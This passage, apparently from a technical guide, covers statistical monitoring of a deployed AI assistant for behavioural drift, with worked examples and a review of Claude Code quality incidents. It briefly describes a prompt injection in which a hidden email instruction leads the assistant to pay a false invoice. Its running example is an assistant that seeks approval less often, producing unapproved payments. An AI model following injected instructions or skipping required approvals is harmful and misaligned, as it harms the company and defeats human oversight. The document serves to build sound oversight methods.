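Conversation history, memory and files are the hardest circumstances to decide on because both users and the agent write them. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. When a conversation approaches the maximum length the model can read, Codex summarises it and starts again from the summary. Codex did this in a growing share of sessions, and tests confirmed that performance fell as the number of summaries in a session rose. That number is useful context if it is rising because users are bringing longer jobs. However, the agent writes the summaries, and it would need more of them if it became wordier.

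One way to handle such cases is to run the comparison twice. The first run holds constant only what was fixed before the assistant's first action in its current role, and the second adds the notes and files it has written since. If a change appears in the first run and vanishes in the second, it probably runs through the assistant's own writing, and somebody should read that writing. (Experiments on inherited history, covered later, test this route directly.)

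### How to measure context

Logged fields, such as the user's department or the tool version, are the simplest measure. They cover only what somebody thought to log, and their categories may be too coarse. Suppose the assistant asks for approval on 40% of small refunds and 90% of contract changes, and both are logged as "sensitive". If the share of refunds among sensitive tasks rises from 60% to 80%, the approval-request rate falls from 60% to 50% even though the assistant's policy has not changed.

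Very fine categories, by contrast, leave too few tasks in each one to compare. Ten circumstances with three values each make 59,049 combinations, so most would be empty in a log of 1,000 tasks. The next section covers methods that adjust for many circumstances at once, which ease this problem but can't supply missing comparisons.

Software can also find the categories. In one of Cobb and Van Looveren's simulations, a clustering algorithm estimated the probability that each record belonged to one of two groups, and the detector used that probability as context. The detector's false alarm rate stayed near the intended level when the groups' sizes changed. A company could apply the same method to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. Cobb and Van Looveren also suggest using a model's own predictions as context when testing whether its inputs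 have changed. But an agent's actions are the equivalent of those predictions, and holding them constant would hide the behaviour under test.

The choice of text matters as much as the choice of algorithm. Daoud, Jerzak and Johansson (2022), in *Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference*, examine texts that measure a circumstance but also contain traces of the treatment. They generated documents in which some paragraphs reflected a hidden circumstance and others reflected the treatment, whose true effect was 5. Ignoring the hidden circumstance gave an estimate of −2.3. Adjusting with the full documents moved the estimate further from the true effect, to −7.0, while removing the paragraphs affected by the treatment brought it to 3.5. The simulation is small and artificial, and the researchers knew exactly which paragraphs to remove, whereas a company would not know this.

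A language model that labels tasks from whole transcripts risks the same leak. In Anthropic's study of coding sessions, Claude rated users' expertise partly by who tended to correct whom. If a new version of the agent made more mistakes, users would correct it more often and might look more expert. Holding rated expertise constant would then hide part of the agent's decline.

Anthropic checked its labels of the work against automatic records, which showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. But code changes also result from the agent's behaviour, so this check can't rule out a leak. Anthropic was studying how people use the tool, and the whole transcript is a sensible source for that. To monitor drift, however, the company should show the labelling model only the request and the circumstances before the assistant began to act.

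### Deciding what may vary

Cobb and Van Looveren designed their detector to ignore any change that a change in context can explain. Whoever chooses the context variables therefore decides which changes will never raise an alert. That choice is partly a matter of policy, because a context can explain an action without making it acceptable.

For example, an outsider might hide an instruction in an email that leads the assistant to pay a false invoice. The email explains the payment, and the assistant might have done the same a year ago. If the monitor treated "email contains instructions" as context that is allowed to vary, a wave of such attacks would not trigger an alert. The company needs to watch that circumstance separately, even while holding it constant to test whether the assistant has changed. Similarly, the managers who own the spending rules should decide whether a rise in unapproved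 payments is an acceptable result of a higher limit.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In the spring of 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had gotten worse. Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and that users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product around its models. Anthropic's API, which developers use to access the models directly, was unaffected.

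| In force | What Anthropic changed | Sessions affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, to shorten waits | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, at the default setting | Users found it less intelligent |
| March 26 to April 10 | Cleared old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour; a bug repeated this on every later turn | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, after a long pause | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
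| April 16 to April 20 | Told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Worse coding; a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus models |

Because the changes affected different sessions at different times, their combined effect looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. In early April, someone who had chosen high effort and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing, while a colleague who used the default setting and left sessions idle for long periods would have had two of the problems at once. Between April 10 and April 16, none of the three changes was active. Anthropic found the first complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

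Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems for several reasons. In tests, medium effort had lowered intelligence only slightly and made waits much shorter. Anthropic accepted that tradeoff and later called it the wrong one. The bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests failed to catch it. Two unrelated experiments, one of them internal, also made it hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took over a week. Anthropic had tested the length instruction for several weeks without seeing a decline. It found the 3% drop only when it used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines of the prompt one by one.

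Anthropic raised the default effort again, fixed the bug and withdrew the instruction about length. It promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version. It will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions the product gives the model. It will test changes that might reduce intelligence for a trial period and release them gradually. Anthropic is also giving its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code, because Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had that access.

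One user's data show how hard the diagnosis was to make from outside. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) presents an analysis, written by Claude, of 6,852 sessions. (InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* credits the audit to Stella Laurenzo.) The agent read 6.6 files for each one it edited before February 13, but only 2.0 after March 8. The analysis attributed the drop to a change that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that this change affected only the display. He pointed instead to the lower default effort and to a change on February 9, after which the model set the length of its own thinking.

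The user's work had also changed. The user ran one to three sessions at a time in February and more than five, across ten projects, in early March. The analysis did not hold this constant. The ratio of reads to edits had already fallen to 2.8 by the week of February 16, before the first of Anthropic's three changes, so those changes can't explain the whole decline. Some of the decline may reflect the February change, and some may reflect the change in the user's work.

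Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that sent some requests to the wrong type of server. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users had persistent trouble while others had none. When OpenAI's Codex team investigated complaints about Codex in 2025, it looked for patterns by model, software version, operating system, time of day, server cluster, hardware and subscription plan. It found several small faults and changes in how people used the product, but no single large fault.

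An agent that stops reading files before editing them may look as if it has stopped caring about the quality of its work. To rule out simpler causes, the company must log the configuration as part of the context: the model version, the reasoning effort, the full system prompt, the version of the surrounding software and the rules for keeping or deleting history. It should also log which model did each part of a job. InfoQ cites users who found, only through detailed logs, that Claude Code handed tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected. If the agent chooses when to delegate, the monitor should treat delegation as an action. The company can't log everything, because only the provider can see which type of server answers a request, and a fault there may look to the company like a change in its agent.

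## Adjusting for a changed mix of tasks and users

After choosing which circumstances to hold constant, the company can estimate how the old assistant would have handled the current tasks and compare that with what the current assistant did. A spreadsheet is enough for a few task types, but the company needs statistical models when there are many circumstances to hold constant, and errors in those models can also cause false alarms.

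### Comparing rates within each task type

Stratification compares the two periods within each kind of task and then combines the differences. Let r₀(k) be the share of tasks of kind k on which the assistant asked for approval in the reference period, r₁(k) the share now, and q₁(k) the share of current work that is of kind k. The combined difference is

D = Σ_k q₁(k) [r₁(k) − r₀(k)]

In case B, where the overall rate stayed at 20%, D is 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × (−25) = −15 points. The standard error is about 2.2 points, so D is about 7 standard errors below zero. In case A, D is 0.

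Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in a combined figure. If the assistant asked 10 points more often on routine tasks and 10 points less often on sensitive ones, D would be 0 with an equal mix. To catch this, the company can square the z-score for each kind of task and add the squares. With two kinds of task and no change in policy, the sum exceeds 6 about 5% of the time. In case B, the sum is about 50.

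Stratification is enough when a few logged categories capture the circumstances that matter and each category contains at least several dozen tasks in both periods. Its main advantage is that the managers who own the spending rules can check every number. It fails when the company has to hold many circumstances constant at once.

### Reweighting the reference period

Importance weighting makes the old tasks resemble the current ones by counting some of them more than others. The company wants the old policy's average over current contexts, and it can rewrite that as an average over the reference period, which it has in its log:

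Σ_c p₁(c) π₀(a|c) = Σ_c p₀(c) w(c) π₀(a|c), where w(c) = p₁(c) / p₀(c)

The importance weight w(c) is the context's current frequency divided by its reference frequency. In case B, routine tasks fell from 80% to 50% of the work, so each old routine task gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Sensitive tasks rose from 20% to 50%, so each old one gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The old assistant asked on 80 routine and 120 sensitive tasks, so its expected rate on the current mix is (80 × 0.625 + 120 × 2.5)/1,000 = 35%. The current assistant asked on 20% of current tasks, so the fall due to policy change is again 15 points.

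Unequal weights make the estimate less precise, because a few old tasks now carry much of the evidence. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

For case B this is 1,000²/1,562.5 = 640, so the 1,000 reference tasks give about as much information as 640 tasks drawn directly from the current mix. *Covariate Shift Corrected Conditional Randomization Test* (2024) reports that a general test based on importance sampling can lose power in this way.

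Weighting is most useful when the context has many parts and nobody can simply count frequencies. The company then pools the tasks from both periods and trains a classifier to estimate e(c), the probability that a task with context c is a current one. By Bayes' rule,

w(c) = [e(c) / (1 − e(c))] × (n₀ / n₁)

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of reference and current tasks. In case B, 500 of the 700 sensitive tasks are current, so e is 5/7, the odds are 2.5 and the weight is 2.5, as before. The classifier must see only the context. If it also saw the assistant's actions, the weights would absorb the change the company is looking for.

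Errors in the weights can look exactly like policy change. In case A, the assistant's policy has not changed and the current rate is 35%. If the classifier underestimates the shift and yields weights of 0.75 and 2 instead of 0.625 and 2.5, the expected rate is 30%, and the company sees a false rise of 5 points. With 1,000 tasks per period, this is more than 2 standard errors. More data of the same kind makes the false alarm more certain, unless it also improves the classifier.

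*General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2024) recommends estimating the weights on one part of the data and running the test on another, since using the same data for both introduces bias. The larger part goes to the weights, and a split of 80% to 20% worked well in the paper's experiments. The paper warns that very large or irregular weights make the results unstable. Capping the weights helps, but it undercounts the contexts that have grown most.

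Another safeguard combines the weights with a model m(c) of how often the old assistant asked in each context:

expected rate = average of m(c) over current tasks + average of w(c) [a − m(c)] over reference tasks

Here a is 1 if the assistant asked and 0 if it did not. Statisticians call this estimate doubly robust because it is right if either the weights or the model is right. In the example above, a correct model (10% and 60%) gives 35% in the first term, and the second term averages to zero even with the wrong weights. *Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings* (Moskvichev, Chau and Sejdinovic, 2026) builds such an estimator for whole distributions of outcomes. Only the product of the errors in the weights and the model has to shrink fast enough, so each can be fairly rough. *De-Biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution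 Testing* (2024) corrects an earlier weighted test for similar reasons.

### Dividing a change between contexts and policy

A company may also want to know how much of a change in its figures came from new work and how much from the assistant. The split given at the start compares the two policies on the current mix of tasks. Comparing them on the old mix is equally valid, but it gives a different answer in case B. The old mix was 80% routine tasks, so the policy change accounts for 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × (−25) = −9 points, and the change in mix accounts for +9.

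Neither order is wrong. The assistant's change was largest on sensitive tasks, so it counts for more when those tasks are common. Economists have faced this choice for decades. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) relates its method to the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition of 1973, which splits an income gap between two groups into a part due to differences in their characteristics and a part due to differences in how much each group earns for the same characteristics.

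Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid choosing either period's mix. They compare the two periods on a "shared distribution", which gives most weight to contexts that are common in both:

s(c) ∝ p₀(c) p₁(c) / [p₀(c) + p₁(c)]

The change then has three parts: moving from the reference contexts to the shared ones under the old policy, switching policies on the shared contexts, and moving from the shared contexts to the current ones under the new policy. The method was built to explain a drop in a model's accuracy, but a company can replace the model's error with a record of whether the assistant asked. In case B, the shared distribution is 68% routine, and the three parts are +5.9, −11.3 and +5.5 points. The weights come from a classifier, as above, but they cannot grow without limit, because a task counts most when the classifier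 rates it about equally likely to come from either period.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, average over all possible orders. They treat each mechanism behind the data as a player in a cooperative game and give it its Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint gain fairly. With m mechanisms in a set M, the share of mechanism d is

φ(d) = (1/m) Σ_S [V(S ∪ {d}) − V(S)] / C(m−1, |S|)

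where S runs over the subsets of M without d, V(S) is the change that would have occurred if only the mechanisms in S had changed, and C(m−1, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. With only two mechanisms, this is the average of the two orders.

| Mix on which the policies are compared | Due to contexts | Due to policy |
|---|---|---|
| Current mix (50% routine) | +15 | −15 |
| Reference mix (80% routine) | +9 | −9 |
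| Shapley value (average of both orders) | +12 | −12 |
| Shared distribution (68% routine) | +11.3 | −11.3 |

A finding that "11 of the 15 points were drift" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which mix was used to calculate it. More important for monitoring, all four methods attribute nothing to policy, apart from sampling error, when the policy has not changed in any context, as in case A. For an alert about the assistant's present conduct, the current mix is the natural choice because it describes the tasks the assistant now carries out.

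The Shapley method can separate more than two causes. For the assistant, these might be which departments send requests, what each department asks for, and how the assistant acts on each request. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, a model that predicted deaths in intensive care performed worse in the American South than in the Midwest, where it was trained. The researchers had deliberately removed older patients from the Midwestern data, and the method attributed 29.5% of the drop in performance to age. After they added older patients and retrained the model, the drop shrank by 36.6%.

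Zhang and colleagues' method requires stronger assumptions: a known causal graph, a complete set of observed variables, and mechanisms that change independently. They show that the same drop in performance can arise from two opposite causal structures, which cannot be distinguished from the data alone. The causal order is easier to establish for a company's assistant than for a hospital, because users' requests clearly come before the assistant's actions. The assumption that mechanisms change independently is harder to defend when the assistant's behavior affects which users come back.

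All these shares need error bars. According to Feng and colleagues, nearly all earlier work inserted machine learning predictions directly into the formulas, which generally does not give valid confidence intervals. They correct the estimates so that the intervals are valid, at least in large samples.

### Finding where the change is concentrated

An average over all tasks can dilute a serious change in a few of them. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proposes SHIFT, a method that first tests whether performance has deteriorated in any sizeable subgroup and then looks for the variables that explain it. The user chooses a minimum subgroup size ε and a tolerance τ. For a change in policy, the null hypothesis is that the deterioration is no larger than τ in every subgroup that makes up at least a share ε of each period's data. A company might set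 ε to 5% of tasks and τ to 5 percentage points, and count each task on which the assistant did not ask as a loss.

SHIFT uses one part of the data to find a suspicious subgroup and the rest to test that subgroup alone, because searching many subgroups and reporting the worst would produce false alarms by chance. In a simulation with 8,000 records from each period, the relation between inputs and outcomes changed only in a subgroup with extreme values of one variable. SHIFT detected the change in 56% of the simulated datasets, compared with 26% and 6% for two general-purpose tests.

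The method also uncovered a fault in the data. A model that predicted readmissions at an academic hospital lost 6.1 points of accuracy on average at a second hospital, but 15.4 points in a subgroup with 41.8% of the patients. The number of emergency visits was the leading explanation for changes in both the patients and the outcomes, but the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. Once Singh and colleagues corrected the discrepancy, the change in patients no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup. Similarly, if the company's software began to label small refunds as "sensitive" halfway through the year, the log would make it look as if the mix of tasks had changed and the assistant had become less careful.

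A decomposition can also only explain changes in the figure it decomposes. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) keeps detection and attribution separate because its attribution method cannot detect a change that does not show up in the monitored metric. For example, the assistant might ask for approval as often as before but start leaving the risks out of its requests. The company needs a test that compares everything the assistant does to catch that.

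### Testing the whole distribution of actions

Conditional two-sample tests ask whether the distribution of actions differs between two periods in any respect, once the context is held constant. Cobb and Van Looveren brought this idea to drift detection in 2022. Their null hypothesis, in the notation used here, is

π₀(·|c) = π₁(·|c) for every context c that occurs in the current period, except a set of probability zero

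The test statistic adapts the maximum mean discrepancy described earlier. It needs one function for the similarity of actions, k, and another for the similarity of contexts. For a given context c, let aᵢ be the old assistant's actions and bⱼ the current assistant's. The estimated squared distance between the two policies at c is

U(c) = Σᵢⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(aᵢ, aⱼ) + Σᵢⱼ βᵢ βⱼ k(bᵢ, bⱼ) − 2 Σᵢⱼ αᵢ βⱼ k(aᵢ, bⱼ)

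The weights αᵢ and βⱼ are large for tasks whose contexts resemble c and close to zero for the rest. They also adjust for how many similar tasks each period contains, so an increase in refunds does not by itself increase the distance. The detector holds out a portion of the current contexts (a quarter in the experiments), computes U at each one, and averages the results.

If the only actions are asking and not asking, and k is 1 for identical actions and 0 otherwise, U(c) is twice the squared difference between the two rates. Without sampling noise, the average is 0 in case A and 0.065 in case B. Because the differences are squared, a rise in asking on one kind of task cannot cancel a fall on another.

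The detector then has to determine how large the average could be by chance. An ordinary permutation test would shuffle the labels "reference" and "current" among all the tasks. In case A, 700 of the 2,000 tasks are sensitive, so after shuffling each period would contain about 350 of them, whereas the real periods contain 200 and 500. Because shuffling removes the link between period and context, the shuffled statistics show how much noise to expect if both periods had about the same mix of contexts. A harmless value can therefore look extreme.

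Cobb and Van Looveren instead use a method that Paul Rosenbaum published in 1984. They estimate e(c), the propensity score, and relabel each task as current with that probability. In case A, a sensitive task becomes "current" with probability 5/7 and a routine one with probability 5/13, so each artificial current period contains about 500 sensitive and 500 routine tasks. The detector repeats the relabeling many times (100 in the experiments), and the p-value is the share of repetitions in which the statistic exceeds its value under the real labels.

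The obvious alternative is subsampling, in which the company picks old tasks whose mix matches the current one and then runs an ordinary test. Cobb and Van Looveren compared the two methods in three settings. In the first, the range of a single context variable narrowed or split into separate clusters. The second was the clustering simulation described earlier, in which two subpopulations changed in size. The third used photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and took a model's own prediction among six broad classes as the context.

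They measured calibration as the distance between the p-values from 100 runs and the even spread that a perfect test would produce. Values between about 0.05 and 0.15 are consistent with a perfect test, and a value near 1 means the p-values are useless. They measured power as the area under the curve of true alarms against false alarms. An area of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect detection.

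| Setting | Measure | Context-aware | Subsampling | Ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of contexts halved | Calibration | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| Subpopulations changed in size | Calibration | 0.12 | 0.38 | – |
| Only one of six predicted classes present | Calibration | 0.08 | 0.89 | – |
| Small shift in one of two context clusters | Power | 0.80 | 0.68 | – |
| Mean of one subpopulation moved | Power | 0.91 | 0.88 | – |
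| One of six image classes changed | Power | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The calibration figures come from samples of about 1,000 records per period (2,048 for the subpopulations), and the power figures come from samples of 1,024. Subsampling did worst with the photographs, where it had to estimate frequencies in six dimensions. It also wastes information, because even after matching the mix it compares actions on refunds with actions on contract changes, which adds noise.

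The results are less encouraging for a company with little data. With 128 photographs per period and one changed class, the context-aware detector's power was 0.55, barely better than guessing. When three or more of the six classes changed, the ordinary test did about as well as the context-aware detector at the larger sample sizes. Conditioning on context helps most when only part of the work changes, which is also when drift would be easiest to overlook.

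Lee and colleagues later proved that if contexts vary continuously, such a test can have no more than 5% power against any alternative if it keeps its false alarm rate at 5% for every possible pair of distributions. When no two tasks are exactly alike, a tiny difference in context could always explain a difference in behaviour. Every useful test therefore depends on the assumption that the agent treats sufficiently similar contexts similarly. For a language model this is plausible but not certain, since a small change of wording can alter its answer.

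Newer tests also offer more choice in how to weight contexts. Moskvichev and colleagues distinguish versions that weight each context by its frequency from one that does not. Cobb and Van Looveren's detector weights by frequency, so a change in how the assistant handles a rare but very large payment hardly affects the result. *Kernel conditional tests from learning-theoretic bounds* (2025) gives guarantees for finite samples and can show the company in which contexts the two periods differ.

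A monitor of agents doesn't have to wait for true labels, which helps these tests carry over to agents. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) found that when labels arrived 1,000 or 2,000 records late, a monitor of predictive models detected changes in the relation between input and label exactly that many records later.

The tests generally assume that records are independent, but an agent's records often aren't. If one employee sends 200 nearly identical refund requests, the assistant's response to the first largely predicts the rest, so counting them as 200 separate pieces of evidence will make the result look far more certain than it is. Steps within a single job have the same problem. The company should treat the job, or even the user, as the unit of comparison, and accept a smaller sample.

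### When the past offers no comparison

All these methods need overlap, which means that current contexts also occurred in the reference period. A test of current conduct doesn't need contexts from the reference period to still occur. If the company has stopped handling travel expenses, the test can ignore the assistant's old behaviour on them.

The first sign of weak overlap is very large weights. Suppose 100 of 1,000 current tasks are requests from a newly bought subsidiary, but only 2 of the 1,000 reference tasks resemble them. Each of those two gets a weight of 50, and the effective sample size falls from 1,000 to about 172. The expected overall rate changes by 5 percentage points depending on whether the assistant happened to ask on one of the two. If the reference period had no such tasks, the weight would be infinite.

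More data of the same kind doesn't help. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measure of a change in conditional behaviour is not well defined when current contexts fall outside the range of the old ones, because its value depends on what one assumes the old policy would have done there. They propose using optimal transport to match each current context with nearby old ones, then comparing behaviour across the pairs. The company can estimate this difference, but it doesn't measure whether the agent's behaviour in a given context has changed, since a subsidiary's request may properly call for a different action from the nearest familiar task.

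Oda's monitor has an explicit output for this situation. It reports "real" when the relation between input and output has changed, "virtual" when only the inputs have changed, and "incomparable" when the two periods barely overlap. It measures how much a record reveals about which period it came from, and splits this into the part that the inputs reveal, Iₓ, and the further part that the output reveals, D. With two equally likely periods, the total cannot exceed ln 2, so

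D ≤ ln 2 − Iₓ

If the inputs alone nearly identify the period, D must be small whatever the model does, so a small D does not show whether behaviour has stayed the same. Oda reports "incomparable" when Iₓ exceeds 90% of ln 2.

On simulated data, the monitor raised no false alarms in 40 runs and detected and correctly classified every change, though with so few runs a false alarm rate of up to about 9% remains possible. It needed 500 to 1,650 records to react, whereas Oda's reimplementation of Prinster and colleagues' WATCH caught the sharpest changes within about 50. None of the simulated shifts was extreme enough to trigger the "incomparable" output, the feature that matters most here, so the benchmark did not test it.

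A single verdict for all traffic is also too coarse for the company. If 12% of its tasks have no precedent, it can still test the other 88%. It needs a rule, fixed in advance, for what counts as a precedent, such as at least 30 similar tasks in the reference period or a weight below 20. It can then report the two groups separately:

| Current tasks | Share of traffic | Expected rate of asking | Observed rate | Verdict |
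|---|---|---|---|---|
| With precedent | 88% | 30% | 25% | Fell by 5 points |
| Without precedent | 12% | Unknown | 50% | Cannot tell |

The company can also calculate bounds on the policy's effect without knowing how often the old assistant would have asked on the unprecedented tasks. The effect on the overall rate lies between 0.88 × (−5) + 0.12 × (−50) = −10.4 points, if the old assistant would always have asked, and 0.88 × (−5) + 0.12 × 50 = +1.6 points, if it would never have asked. These bounds don't account for sampling error. It would be sensible to report the unprecedented tasks' share by value as well as by number, since 12% of tasks may involve half the money.

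Many decompositions hide this gap. Cai and colleagues classify the last part of their method, the move from shared contexts to current ones, as a shift in inputs, which includes contexts that were rare or absent before. That makes sense for a model whose builders want to know what data to collect. It could be misleading for an agent, because behaviour on new tasks also reflects the new policy, and a monitor that attributed this behaviour only to "new work" would clear the assistant without evidence. The company has to run the old assistant on such tasks to learn how it would have handled them.

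### What an adjusted difference means

A difference that remains after these adjustments shows that the policy changed, given the context as the company measured it. A change in something the company didn't measure can look like a change in policy, as an experiment by Cai and colleagues illustrates. They trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict who had a job, and deliberately left out education. Its accuracy was 70% there but 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. The decomposition attributed much of the drop to a changed relation between people's characteristics and employment. When the researchers added education and retrained the model on the West Virginian data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

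An unlogged change in the assistant's tools can look like a change in its policy in the same way, and none of the adjustments described here corrects for this. The company should therefore look for anything else that changed at the same time and add it to the context before suspecting that the policy changed.

The way a company represents context can also affect how much of a change is attributed to the assistant's policy. Cai and colleagues examined a satellite image classifier that had learned to represent old and new images alike. The decomposition attributed less of its drop in accuracy to new inputs, and much more to a changed relation between inputs and labels, than it did for a standard classifier. The classifier performed no better overall than the standard one. A summary of tasks that erases the differences between last year's work and this year's would likewise make any change in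 behavior look like a change in the assistant's policy.

Even with a complete record of the context, the methods do not explain why the policy changed. The 15-point fall in case B could reflect a new objective, a new belief or a lost ability.

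## Monitoring continuously while limiting false alarms

The tests described so far compare two finished samples once. A company that relies on its assistant will want to check the log every day and react as soon as something goes wrong. But a test that has a 5% chance of a false alarm when run once has a much higher chance of producing at least one when run every day.

### Why a daily test keeps raising false alarms

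Suppose the assistant never changes and the company tests each day's tasks at the 5% level. The probability of at least one false alarm in n days is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 51% after two weeks and 95% after 60 days. On average, there is one false alarm every 20 days.

Testing overlapping windows of data doesn't keep false alarms low. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) ran a z-test at the 5% level on a rolling window every time a new observation arrived, which it describes as the usual industry practice. The test raised an alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. In the streams that did change, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change.

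The company could divide the 5% among all its checks, but it would have to know in advance how many there will be. Each check would also become less sensitive, as in Şenol's calculation.

### Never a false alarm, or rarely one

Sequential methods offer two guarantees that hold however often the company looks. Let T be the number of tasks until the first alarm when nothing has changed. An anytime-valid detector limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm:

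P(T < ∞) ≤ α

With α = 1%, no more than about one in 100 unchanged assistants would ever cause an alarm. A detector with a minimum average run length, L, promises less:

E[T] ≥ L

If L is 20,000 and the assistant handles 1,000 tasks a week, the company will wait at least 20 weeks on average for a false alarm. One will probably happen eventually, and it may come early. If a false alarm were equally likely at every task, there would be a 5% chance of one in the first week. In return, the company detects real changes sooner, especially after a long quiet period.

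### From a score to an alarm

Conformal test martingales give the anytime-valid guarantee without assuming a particular data distribution. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) proposed running them alongside a deployed predictor to show when it needs retraining. A martingale can be understood as a gambler's wealth in a fair game, where the expected wealth after the next bet equals the current wealth. Here, the imaginary gambler bets that the data have changed.

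The detector first gives each record a nonconformity score, v, which is higher the stranger the record looks. For a predictive model, the score is often the size of its error. The detector then compares the new score with n reference scores to get a p-value:

p = (number of scores above v + u × number of scores equal to v) / (n + 1)

The count includes the new score, and u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If nothing has changed, the new score is equally likely to take any rank, so p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A run of small p-values means strange records have become common.

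Before seeing each p-value, the gambler chooses a bet ε of −1, 0 or 1. The bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by

h(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5)

When p is evenly spread, h(p) averages 1 whatever the bet, so the game is fair. With ε = −1, the gambler wins when p is small: a p-value of 0.05 multiplies wealth by 1.45, and one of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. Starting from 1, wealth after t records is the product

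M_t = h(p₁) × h(p₂) × … × h(p_t)

The detector raises an alarm when M_t reaches a threshold c. Jean Ville showed in 1939 that if nothing has changed, the probability that M_t ever reaches c is at most 1/c, so a threshold of 100 limits the false alarm probability to 1%. Similarly, a gambler who starts a fair game with 1 and stops at 100 has an expected final wealth of at most 1, so the probability of reaching 100 is at most 1%. Thirteen p-values of 0.05 in a row bring M_t to about 125, which passes the threshold.

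A gambler who always bets at full size will slowly lose wealth when nothing has changed, because a gain followed by a loss of the same percentage leaves less than the starting amount. After 100 ordinary tasks, wealth would typically be about 1% of its starting value, and it would then take 25 consecutive p-values of 0.05 to pass the threshold. Practical detectors therefore spread the stake over several bets, including ε = 0, and shift it among them as evidence comes in.

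For a minimum average run length, a new gambler joins at every task with one fresh unit of money, and the detector adds up everyone's wealth:

R_t = (1 + R_{t−1}) × h(p_t)

Statisticians call this the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. The detector reacts quickly to a change because the gamblers who join just after it have no earlier losses. But the total, R_t, grows by about one unit per task even when nothing changes, so it will eventually pass any threshold. Raising an alarm when R_t ≥ c guarantees an average run length (the average number of tasks before a false alarm) of at least c.

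### How WATCH ignores harmless shifts

An ordinary conformal martingale tests for any change in the data, so new work can set it off, as with the simple detectors. Prinster and colleagues designed WATCH to ignore mild changes in a model's inputs while detecting changes in the relation between inputs and labels.

WATCH replaces the equal counts in the p-value with importance weights, which make the reference records resemble current ones. With weights w̃ᵢ that sum to 1,

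p = Σᵢ w̃ᵢ [1(vᵢ > v) + u · 1(vᵢ = v)]

Here 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If only the inputs have shifted and the weights are right, the p-values are evenly spread again and the gambler can't expect to win. An alarm therefore means the relation between inputs and labels has changed or the weights are wrong.

A second, unweighted martingale looks only at the inputs, scoring each by its distance from the nearest earlier ones. When its wealth passes a threshold, WATCH freezes the reference set and begins to estimate weights with a classifier, which it keeps updating. The two detectors together also suggest a cause:

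| Inputs-only detector | Main detector | Diagnosis for a predictive model | Reading for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Quiet | No shift found | No change found |
| Alarm | Quiet | Mild covariate shift | New mix of work, same policy |
| Quiet | Alarm | Concept shift | Changed policy |
| Alarm | Alarm | Extreme covariate shift | Unfamiliar work, changed policy or both |

Prinster and colleagues tested the benign case on a survey of Americans' medical spending. They fed the detectors 3,000 records one at a time, changed the mix of people after the first 500, and repeated this with 200 random seeds. The model's prediction intervals were supposed to contain the true value 90% of the time. After the change, the ordinary method's intervals contained it more often than before, yet the ordinary martingale raised an alarm under both kinds of guarantee. WATCH narrowed its intervals, kept their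 coverage on target and raised no alarm. These results are averages over the 200 runs, so they don't show how often individual runs gave false alarms.

In another experiment, the researchers brightened photographs and reduced the share left unaltered. At the mildest of five levels, with more than half the photographs unaltered, the ordinary martingale soon raised an alarm and WATCH did not. At the third level, with 40% unaltered, WATCH's wealth rose but stayed below the alarm threshold. At the fifth, with 30% unaltered, WATCH raised an alarm. WATCH therefore treats a shift as severe when its weights stop working. A company might use a different criterion, since an assistant can do harm on new tasks even if its policy and the weights are exactly right.

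The researchers compared WATCH with a method that tracks the model's error rate directly, from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021). They tested both on harmful changes in the relation between inputs and labels. The table shows the average number of records between the change and the alarm.

| Data | WATCH, at most 1% ever | Error tracking, at most 1% ever | WATCH, run length 20,000 | Error tracking, run length 20,000 |
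|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
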